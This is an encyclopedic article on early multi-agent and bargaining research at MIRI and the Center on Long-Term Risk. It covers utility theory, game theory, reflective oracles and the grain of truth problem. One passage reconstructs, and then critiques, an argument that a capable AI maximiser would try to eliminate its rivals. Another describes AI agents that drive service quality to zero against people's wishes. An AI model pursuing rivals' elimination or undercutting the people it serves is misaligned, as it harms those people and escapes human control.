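# Multi-agent and bargaining research in early agent foundations and suffering-risk groups

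## The research groups and the charge of neglect

Multi-agent research in AI safety is the study of how several advanced AI systems, built by different people for different purposes, might interact. It asks whether they would cooperate, threaten each other or fight, and what their designers can do about it beforehand. Two small groups took up the subject early. Researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked from 2013 on cooperation between programs that can read each other's source code. The Foundational Research Institute, a younger group now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote about arms races, threats and failures of bargaining. Both groups often modelled an advanced AI as a utility maximiser, an agent that assigns a number to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest average. Critics have charged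 that this model led AI safety researchers to neglect worlds with many agents.

### Maximisers and games

Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the numerical values an agent assigns to possible outcomes. For example, an agent might value winning a contract at 10 and losing it at 0, and have the option of settling for a sure outcome it values at 5. If it puts its chance of winning at 0.6, competing has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility, so it competes. The values can represent anything the agent cares about, including other people's welfare, so the model does not assume selfishness.

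That chance of 0.6 leaves out a good deal if the rival for the contract is also choosing a strategy. In game theory, a game is a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A game can have more than one equilibrium. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left, and also if both keep right.

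MIRI's researchers worked on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game in game theory. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The table lists player A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
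| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A gets more by defecting either way, so defection is what game theorists call dominant, and the same is true for B. Two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 2 each from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, since in every other outcome at least one player could gain a point by switching to defection.

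If A thinks that B will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating has an expected utility of 2*p* and defecting has 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, which is exactly one more whatever *p* is. This calculation assumes that *p* stays the same whichever action A picks. The assumption fails when a program plays against an exact copy of itself, running the same code on the same input. Both copies choose the same action, so they get either 2 each or 1 each, and cooperation looks better. MIRI's researchers worked on cases where the assumption fails.

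People in AI safety who apply such games to the future usually imagine a multipolar world, in which several powerful AI systems or actors coexist and none dominates. In a unipolar world, one system or actor is so far ahead that it has no equal to bargain with.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*; Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July. Singularity University acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two, as MIRI (2013) explained at the end of January. The institute launched a new website a month later, and MIRI's *Welcome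 to Intelligence.org* (2013) connected the site's design with a shift from "movement-building" to technical research. The institute's stated mission was to develop "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems", which it hoped would make such systems safer and more reliable.

Much of the technical research began in small workshops. The first ran from 11 to 18 November 2012 and had four participants, whom MIRI (2013) listed as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. All four later co-wrote *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studies programs that cooperate in that game. Another co-author, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire, announced the preprint on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI where MIRI's researchers and many amateurs discussed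 decision theory. He wrote that the paper was one of three projects from the second workshop, in April 2013, and that it grew out of ideas people had posted on the forum.

So MIRI was considering a question about two agents, among other topics, within months of turning to technical work. The workshops later covered a wider range of topics. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists a three-day meeting in Berkeley in December 2016, the third on machine learning and AI safety, which Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and LaVictoire still attended.

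### From the Foundational Research Institute to the Center on Long-Term Risk

The second group, the Foundational Research Institute, started from ethics. Brian Tomasik, a software engineer at Microsoft, had written essays on reducing suffering since 2006. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* reports that he ran a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to find a name for a new organisation that would research future suffering, and that he left Microsoft for full-time research that October. Volunteers did all the work in 2013, and expenses for 2014 came to 28,422 US dollars, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*. Tomasik, who describes himself as a co-founder, raised the entire budget for 2015 and hired the first full-time employee. The institute became a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity.

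The Foundational Research Institute's stated purpose was to find out how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future, including animals and possible artificial minds. Gloor's *Our Mission* described its scope as ranging from ethics, consciousness and game theory to global cooperation and AI safety. By 2017 the institute was in Berlin, and its executive director, Max Daniel, was presenting it to the effective altruism movement as the only organisation with a mission to reduce s-risks. Mike Johnson (2017) reported this in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, which argued against the institute's theory of consciousness.

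An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk at first took this to mean far more suffering than Earth has seen in its history. One reader objected that if a somewhat more competent humanity settled many planets, each about as happy and unhappy as Earth, that might count as an s-risk. The center has since changed the definition to cover events whose suffering is significant relative to the future suffering one should expect anyway and could do something about.

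A group with this concern has reason to study bargaining because bargaining can involve threats. An AI system that is merely indifferent to people has no particular reason to make them suffer, but a party that makes a threat has a reason to bring about something terrible, because the threat works only if its target dreads the outcome. In the preface to its research agenda on cooperation and conflict, which it began publishing in December 2019, the group listed threats by powerful AI agents against altruistic values among what may be the largest sources of expected suffering.

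The Center on Long-Term Risk took its present name on 6 March 2020. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) called the old name "confusing and grandiose" for a research group of that size, and noted that UK law protects the word "institute". By then the group had moved to London and hired Jesse Clifton as research director. It became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and the foundation that had housed it ceased operations in 2025. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, according to the group's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Its *About us* page now names two concerns, harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them.

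### The charge in two parts

The Center on Long-Term Risk, one of the two groups, made part of the charge itself in an overview of its multi-agent research. It saw a relative lack of expertise in the relevant kind of multi-agent work among people interested in AI safety, and thought that "a focus on single-agent (or human-AI) systems" was probably one cause. The other cause it gave was that the subject draws on more fields. It also found very little work, compared with research on alignment, on how AI systems that serve their principals well might still fail to cooperate with each other. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its principal, the person or group it acts for, wants.

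None of this shows a fault in modelling AI as a utility maximiser. To blame the model for the field's habits, a critic needs to show both that it implies a world with only one agent and that the people who used it ignored worlds with many agents. The first claim is logical and the second is historical, and either could be true without the other.

The logical claim is a reconstruction; the Center on Long-Term Risk does not assert it. The best case for it goes roughly as follows. If an agent's choices do not fit expected-utility maximisation, someone could offer it a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off, and a highly capable AI would probably not let that happen. So it would act as a maximiser. More resources and fewer rivals help with almost any goal, so a capable maximiser would try to get rid of its rivals, and the first to pull far enough ahead would succeed. The argument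 depends on this last step, which concerns the speed of AI progress and the size of the lead that one developer can build up. The definition of a utility maximiser does not fix how many of them there are. With slower progress or smaller leads, the same maximisers with the same goals would face rivals they could not remove, and would have to deter them or strike deals with them.

A milder version is more plausible. With a single maximiser, an analyst can assign probabilities to how the world will respond and work out the best action. With two, the best action for each depends on a forecast of the other, which is also making forecasts. The single case is easier to start with, and researchers who start there may stay there. But that is a claim about how researchers behave, so it needs historical evidence.

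The strict version of the historical claim is false for these two groups. MIRI did not treat its work on the Prisoner's Dilemma as a sideline. *Robust Cooperation* (2014), MIRI's history of how the workshops produced the paper, is subtitled *A Case Study in Friendly AI Research*, and "Friendly AI" was the institute's old term for the whole project of making advanced AI safe. The Foundational Research Institute included game theory in its mission statement.

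Still, the criticism has some basis. In discussing the future, the same mission statement describes "an artificial superintelligence", in the singular, which invents new technologies by itself and keeps its goals for perhaps millions of years. A single-round game between two programs is also very different from an economy full of AI systems with different owners. It leaves out most of what later writers called structural risk, which comes from actors' incentives and environment rather than from one actor's malice or one system's malfunction.

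The charge is stronger as a claim about proportions. The group most concerned with conflict between AI systems is small, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) described progress on one of its two research agendas as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". Whether a small share amounts to neglect depends on what the share ought to be. Someone can expect many superintelligent systems to exist and still think the urgent task is to get each of them to do what its principal wants. Competition between developers makes that task more urgent because it leaves less time to be careful. On this view, work on one system at a time reflects a priority and does not imply a forecast that only one will exist.

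The Center on Long-Term Risk disagrees about the priority. Its overview lists causes of conflict, such as incompatible commitments, that could lead to catastrophe even between systems each aligned with its own principal. The disagreement is about how much of the multi-agent problem would remain after the single-agent problem was solved, and counting papers cannot settle that.

### Main works, 2013 to 2026

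- June 2013: LaVictoire posts the draft on robust cooperation to LessWrong.
- January 2014: Barasz and colleagues publish the full paper on programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- May 2014: MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) announces a shortened version for a workshop at the AAAI-14 conference.
- September 2016: David Althaus and Lukas Gloor publish *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*.
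- June 2017: Max Daniel introduces s-risks in a talk at the Effective Altruism Global conference in Boston.
- August 2017: Caspar Oesterheld publishes *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.
- February 2018: Tobias Baumann publishes *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, on giving an agent an extra goal so that threats are aimed at something harmless.
- December 2019: the Center on Long-Term Risk, still under its old name, starts to post its agenda on cooperation and conflict; the finished document dates from 2020.
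- 2021: the Center on Long-Term Risk makes cooperation and conflict its first focus area, with plans to study bargaining between learning systems.
- April 2026: the Center on Long-Term Risk publishes a new agenda on safe Pareto improvements, changes to the instructions of AI delegates that leave every principal at least as well off.

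## How expected-utility theory leads to game theory

The usual justification for modelling an advanced AI as a utility maximiser is a theorem from the 1940s about a single agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern included it in a book about situations with several agents. Moving from one agent to several is a short step, but it requires assumptions beyond those of the theorem.

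### The axioms and the theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. In the notation below, L ≽ M means that the agent likes L at least as much as M, and *p*L + (1 − *p*)N is a lottery that gives L with probability *p* and N otherwise. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both, if the agent is indifferent).
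- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between M and *p*L + (1 − *p*)N.
- Independence: for any N and any *p* above 0, L ≽ M exactly when *p*L + (1 − *p*)N ≽ *p*M + (1 − *p*)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both options leaves their order unchanged.

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that L ≽ M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility as M. Conversely, any agent whose preferences can be represented this way satisfies all four axioms.

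The proof constructs a utility function that gives the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. By continuity, for any outcome in between there is a probability *q* at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *q* and the worst otherwise. That *q* is the outcome's utility. For example, if an agent is indifferent between a sure settlement and an even chance of winning or losing a contract, the settlement has a utility of 0.5. By independence, the agent likes a lottery just as much when every outcome in it is replaced by its equivalent gamble. Any lottery then reduces to one overall probability of getting the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility.

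The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. A function *v* ranks all lotteries by expected value in the same way as *u* exactly when *v* = *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive affine transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ in their zero point and the size of a degree.

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post, says the standard defence of all four is that an agent who violates them can be exploited. It describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial and says independence contributes most to the theory's conclusions. Most alternative theories of choice relax or drop independence. If an advanced AI violated it, expected-utility theory would describe that AI badly, whether or not it had competitors.

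### A theorem in a book on games

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern set out to show that typical problems of economic behaviour are "strictly identical" with suitable games of strategy. Utility was a means to that end. They called their standpoint on it "mainly opportunistic", said that measuring it was not their main concern, and assumed for simplicity that everyone in the economy is after money. The first edition came out in 1944, and they added the derivation of expected utility from axioms in an appendix to the second edition in 1947.

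The appendix did not state independence explicitly, which confused readers for some years. According to Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), the economist Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. The paper traces the axiom's first appearance in print to two papers of 1950, one by the economist Jacob Marschak and the other "The Bargaining Problem" by the mathematician John Nash. Nash needed expected utility to analyse how two parties might divide the gains from a deal. So the theory of the single rational agent and the theory of several agents developed together, partly in the same publications.

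### From one agent to two

Suppose an inspector has to decide whether to visit a factory where an old pipe sometimes leaks waste into a river. A visit catches any leak but takes a day, and she values the result at 2 whether or not the pipe leaks. If she stays away, she gets 3 when the pipe holds and 0 when it leaks. If the pipe leaks with probability *q*, visiting has an expected utility of 2 and staying away has 3(1 − *q*), so she should visit if *q* is above 1/3. This is an ordinary decision under uncertainty with one agent.

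Now suppose the pipe is sound, and waste enters the river only if the factory's manager decides to dump it. The inspector's calculation is the same, except that *q* is now the probability that the manager dumps the waste. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defended treating other people's choices this way, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes. He wrote that "there is no special concept of rationality" for such cases, and that other agents' acts are just more facts about an uncertain world.

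Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with objective chances. An inspector might have such a figure for a pipe with a long record of failures, but not for one manager's decision on one day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that the formalism also allows probabilities to be degrees of belief, as in the work of Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage. Savage's 1954 framework derives both a utility function and a set of such beliefs from an agent's preferences. Treating the manager's decision as an uncertain fact therefore already requires a stronger theory than von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem.

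The manager also makes a forecast. He gets 1 if he complies, 4 if he dumps unobserved and 0 if the inspector catches him. The table lists the inspector's payoff first.

| | Manager complies | Manager dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Inspector stays away | 3, 1 | 0, 4 |

If he expects a visit, he complies. If she expects him to comply, she stays away, and if he expects her to stay away, he dumps. If she expects him to dump, she visits, and the cycle repeats. In each of the four cells, one of them would gain by switching, so no pair of definite choices is a Nash equilibrium.

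There is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to actions. Let *p* be the probability that she visits. The expected utilities are:

- Inspector, visiting: 2(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 2
- Inspector, staying away: 3(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 3 − 3*q*
- Manager, complying: 1*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1
- Manager, dumping: 0*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 4*p*

The inspector is indifferent when 2 = 3 − 3*q*, so *q* = 1/3. The manager is indifferent when 1 = 4 − 4*p*, so *p* = 3/4. If she visits with probability 3/4 and he dumps with probability 1/3, each strategy is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can mix.

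Treating the manager like the pipe can give the wrong answer. Suppose the government introduces a fine that lowers his payoff from being caught to −4. An analyst who holds the probability of an inspection fixed at 3/4 would calculate the expected utility of dumping as 4 × 1/4 − 4 × 3/4 = −2 and predict that the manager will stop. But if he stopped, the inspector would have no reason to visit. In the new equilibrium, 4(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 1, so the probability of a visit halves to *p* = 3/8. The probability of dumping stays at *q* = 1/3 because the inspector's payoffs have not changed. Real inspectors and managers may not settle at this equilibrium, but the analyst's forecast is still hard to defend because it ignores the inspector's reason for visiting.

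### Why utilities do not imply a single agent

The charge that the utility-maximiser picture implies a world with one agent fails at the level of logic. The argument against it has four premises:

1. The axioms concern an agent's preferences between lotteries, whatever the outcomes are and whatever makes them uncertain.
2. An outcome can depend on what another agent does.
3. That other agent can satisfy the axioms too.
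4. When the outcome for each of several agents depends on the choices of all of them, they are in a game, and the standard description of a game includes a utility function for each player.

It follows that a utility maximiser can exist alongside other utility maximisers. This conclusion is modest, but the premises are very hard to deny, and the fourth is nearly true by definition.

The utility framing can also expose problems that an analyst would miss by looking at each system separately. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. People want the highest possible quality. The agents want nearly the same thing, but the one that chooses the lower level gets a bonus of 4, and each gets 2 if they tie.

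If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. If both are at 6, each gets 8, and one that drops to 5 gets 9. Each agent has the same incentive to undercut the other at every level until both choose 0 and get 2 each. An agent that then raised its quality alone would get nothing. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms that consider only the agent's own utility to end up there. Adding more quality levels can bring the agents' goals as close to people's as one likes, relative to the range of outcomes, so an auditor who checked either agent alone would find its goals almost perfect. The only equilibrium is still for both to choose 0.

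### What the axioms leave out

Game theory does not follow from the expected-utility axioms alone. The largest gap is that the axioms do not guarantee that players have correct beliefs about each other. Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet, and each can go to a good café or a mediocre one. They get 2 each if they meet at the good café, 1 each if they meet at the mediocre one, and 0 if they miss each other. If Ann expects Bob at the mediocre café and Bob expects Ann at the good one, Ann goes to the mediocre café, Bob goes to the good one, and they miss each other. Both have maximised expected utility, but the outcome is not an equilibrium.

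Two players' choices form a Nash equilibrium if both players are rational and each is right about what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this result does not depend on common knowledge of rationality, which many people take to be a basic assumption of game theory. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common belief in rationality lets players discard any option that is worse than some alternative (possibly a mixed one) whatever the others do, then repeat the process with the options that remain. This brings the two service agents down to 0, but it rules out nothing for the friends, or for the inspector and the manager.

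The conditions are stricter when players are unsure what the others will do, or when there are more than two players. In a result that the encyclopedia credits largely to Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger, the players' expectations form a Nash equilibrium if three conditions hold. The players start from a common set of probabilities that treats their choices as independent. All are rational and certain that the others are. What each expects of the others is common knowledge. On this reading, nobody needs to choose at random, because the manager's 1/3 is the inspector's degree of belief that he will dump. But the result covers only what players expect. At *p* = 3/4 and *q* = 1/3, both are indifferent between their options, so any of the four cells could be the outcome.

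It is also unclear how players who choose at the same time come to have correct beliefs about each other. Custom helps when people decide which side of the road to drive on, but two new AI systems with no shared history might have no customs to rely on. An agent that tries to work out the other's reasoning must also work out the other's reasoning about its own, and so on. MIRI's researchers later tackled this regress with idealised devices called reflective oracles.

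Even if the players' beliefs are correct, it is still unclear which equilibrium to expect. Both friends prefer the good café, but meeting at the mediocre one is also an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each goes to the good café with probability 1/3 and has an expected utility of only 2/3. The axioms do not determine which of the three the friends will play. The problem is harder in repeated games, which can have a vast number of equilibria. Conitzer and Oesterheld list the choice among them as an obstacle to relying on repetition for cooperation.

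Expected-utility theory also provides no way to compare utilities between agents. Each utility function has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so adding two together has no meaning until someone fixes a common scale. In the inspection game, the payoffs for "stays away, complies" and "stays away, dumps" both add up to 4. Multiplying the manager's payoffs by ten leaves the manager's preferences unchanged, but the totals become 13 and 40. If the inspector's payoffs are multiplied instead, the totals become 31 and 4. The equilibrium is the same in all three versions, so predicting behaviour does not require a common scale, but adding utilities to judge which outcome is best overall does. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which concerns one decision-maker acting for several people, does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get.

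These gaps weaken the claim that utility theory leads to game theory by itself, but not the four premises, since even an incomplete account of how maximisers interact is about more than one maximiser.

### What the logical point cannot settle

A critic can accept all of this and still hold the milder view that the utility framing led researchers to focus on a lone agent. An analyst can fold everyone else into the probabilities and solve a single maximisation problem, and Stalnaker himself compares other people's acts to chance events and natural disasters, among other things. The notation doesn't show that the manager, unlike the pipe, will respond to a change in the inspector's plans. Conitzer and Oesterheld also argue that advanced AI needs new work on the foundations of game theory, so a researcher who wanted to study many AI systems could not simply apply the existing tools.

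The history of economics counts against a strong version of this claim. Economists have long used the same formalism to analyse conflict as well as individual choices under risk, as *Utility Theory* (1988) noted. If the framing alone led people to overlook other agents, economists should have overlooked them too. The comparison is imperfect, because economists began by studying trade, which requires more than one agent. Researchers who began by asking how to make one machine safe could more easily leave other agents out, and the mathematics may have reinforced that habit.

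## How a utility maximiser can model other utility maximisers

An agent that models other agents by assigning probabilities to their actions needs a way to work out those probabilities. If the others are also utility maximisers, this leads to a regress in which each agent reasons about the others' reasoning. In 2015, researchers at MIRI described the reflective oracle, an idealised device that supplies consistent probabilities in this situation. An agent with access to one can maximise expected utility among similar agents while treating them like any other part of its environment.

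### Two programs that know each other's code

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins it if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider a version in which both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so each player either definitely plays heads or definitely plays tails.

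Suppose each program can predict the other perfectly. If the matcher is going to play heads, the mismatcher predicts this and plays tails. But the matcher predicts that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Assuming that the matcher plays tails leads to a similar contradiction, so the two programs cannot both predict correctly and both play to win.

If each program tries to predict the other in the obvious way, by running its code, neither ever makes a move. The matcher runs the mismatcher's code, which runs the matcher's code, and so on without end. The economist Ken Binmore described this difficulty in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He wrote that a universal machine can predict its opponents, but cannot do so perfectly "and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

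Extra computing power alone does not let players predict each other. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer. A halting oracle, for example, reveals whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop. A player with a halting oracle could predict any ordinary program but not, in general, another player with the same oracle.

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. In the only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. But describing the game this way requires first listing the players and separating them from the rest of the world. An AI system in the world is not given such a list, and Fallenstein and colleagues object that players are physical things, like rocks or clouds.

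### Why AIXI has no hypothesis about its equals

The standard mathematical ideal of a single agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

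AIXI is not computable, and it lies outside the class of things it can have hypotheses about. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that it is not even limit-computable, which means that no program can produce guesses that always converge on what AIXI would do. They also found a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this version is still outside the class. So if AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, none of its hypotheses is true, and the theorem that its predictions converge on the truth no longer applies.

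The charge of neglect has some support, because AIXI, the best-known formal model of a very capable maximiser, left out other agents of equal power. But the fault was in its list of hypotheses, and MIRI's researchers treated it as a fault. Slides for a talk on Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, called it "a pretty fundamental flaw", because equally powerful systems matter in the real world.

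### What a reflective oracle answers

A reflective oracle takes a machine *M* and a probability *p*, and answers the question "Is the probability that *M* returns 1 greater than *p*?" The machine can flip coins, and it can also query the same oracle, so some questions are about the oracle's own answers. For any machine that is certain to stop and return 0 or 1, the oracle has to meet two conditions:

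- If *M* returns 1 with probability above *p*, the oracle always answers 1, meaning yes.
- If *M* returns 1 with probability below *p*, the oracle always answers 0, meaning no.

When the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle can answer at random, with any odds. This prevents paradoxes. For example, a machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, and then return the opposite. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 and the machine would always return 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0 and the machine would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The oracle then answers 0 and 1 equally often, which satisfies both of its conditions.

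Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for all machines at once. They use a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist. The proof does not provide a way to build the oracle.

### Choosing an action with one query

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its utilities lie between 0 and 1. It has a program that simulates the world with the agent's own output replaced by whichever action it is considering. The agent cannot simply run this program many times and take an average, because the simulated world may contain other agents that are simulating it. Instead it writes down, without running it, a machine *E* that returns 1 with probability

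(expected utility of action 1 − expected utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

This is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 if they tie. The agent asks the oracle whether *E* returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes the action whose number the oracle returns. Suppose action 0 earns 20 dollars, with a utility of 1, and action 1 earns 15 dollars, with a utility of 0.75. Then *E* returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the 20 dollars. An agent with more than two actions can compare them in pairs, keeping the better one each time.

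The same method works in Matching Pennies. Let 1 stand for heads, and let *s* and *t* be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher play heads. A win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0. For the matcher, heads has expected utility *t* and tails has expected utility 1 − *t*, so the matcher's machine returns 1 with probability (*t* − (1 − *t*) + 1)/2 = *t*. The mismatcher's machine returns 1 with probability 1 − *s*.

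If *t* were above 1/2, the matcher would always play heads and the mismatcher would always play tails, so *t* would be 0. If *t* were below 1/2, both players would do the reverse, so *t* would be 1. So *t* must be 1/2, and similar reasoning gives *s* = 1/2. Each query is then an exact tie, and the oracle's random answers decide what the players do, so neither agent needs to decide to randomise.

### Players without special status

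This is an instance of Theorem 4.1 in the paper. When each of *n* players has two actions and chooses by this method, their probabilities of choosing action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its two conditions for the *n* queries they make. Any such game with rational payoffs can be set up this way, and for each of its Nash equilibria there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to play it.

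Expected-utility theory alone did not guarantee that players have correct beliefs about each other. Here the oracle supplies those beliefs, and equilibrium follows. An agent does not need to be told which parts of its environment are players, because it makes the same kind of query whether the environment contains ten maximisers or none. In this setting, the theory of a single maximiser becomes game theory when the environment contains other maximisers, which strengthens the case that modelling an agent as a utility maximiser does not require assuming it is the only agent.

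The agent still treats its own output as special. It asks what would happen if that output were different and everything else, including the other agents' code, stayed the same. This is causal decision theory, which judges an action by its effects. The theorem also replaces the assumption that players have correct beliefs with the assumption that they have a device that supplies them. The mathematics guarantees that such a device exists in principle, but does not explain how one would come to be present in the world.

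### Learning about the other players

In Theorem 4.1, each agent already has an accurate description of the world. An agent that has to learn how others behave needs a set of strategies they might be using. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, in a known game repeated forever, players who maximise expected utility eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each starts by giving positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the others are using.

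*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to show the difficulty. It considers strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever, along with the strategy that defects forever only after the other player defects. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also one of these strategies, so the players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or both defecting from some round on.

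If tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, is added to the set of strategies the players consider possible, the best response is no longer in the set. Adding that best response changes what the players believe, which changes their best responses again. A Bayesian agent, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, usually has to be more powerful than anything it has hypotheses about, and AIXI has this problem too.

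The 2016 paper's solution is a hypothesis class containing everything that a program with access to one reflective oracle can compute. A program with the oracle can average over this class and find a best response to the average, so the best response is also in the class. Each agent can therefore consider hypotheses in which other agents are as powerful as itself.

Even with a grain of truth, agents can still fail to learn to play well if they do not know what game they are in. In one of the paper's examples, two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. The mismatcher could win every round by playing the opposite of the matcher's pattern, but it never tries because it starts out almost certain that any departure from heads would bring zero reward forever. Similar beliefs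 keep the matcher from switching to constant heads.

Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. The agents try enough different actions to escape such traps. In any computable environment with several agents, the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to 1. The guarantee covers only situations the agents encounter, since they cannot learn about parts of an unknown world that they never reach.

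Nine years later, two of the three authors helped to correct the paper. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that the earlier work, which concentrated on Thompson sampling, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide a solution for Bayesian players in known repeated games, and show that the players do not need to know that the others are Bayesian. They also explain why earlier impossibility theorems do not apply. One of those theorems assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always picks actions the randomising one was reasonably likely to pick. The oracle's class contains randomising strategies with no such counterpart.

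### Limits of the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, someone could write a machine that calculates the oracle's answer to a question about the machine itself and then does the opposite. The machine in the earlier paradox queried the oracle, but this one would calculate the odds of each answer itself, so random answers would not avoid the contradiction. Leike and colleagues found a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. Their algorithm fills in approximate answers to a growing list of queries, checks them for consistency and backtracks when it gets stuck. The answers eventually settle, but nobody running the algorithm could tell how close they were to the final ones. Approximation is therefore possible in principle but far from practical.

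Reflective oracles also leave unexplained why players reach one equilibrium rather than another. Ann and Bob's choice between two cafés has three equilibria, each corresponding to a different reflective oracle, and all three oracles satisfy the same conditions. The two friends must also share an oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two AI systems from rival developers do not obviously fit either description.

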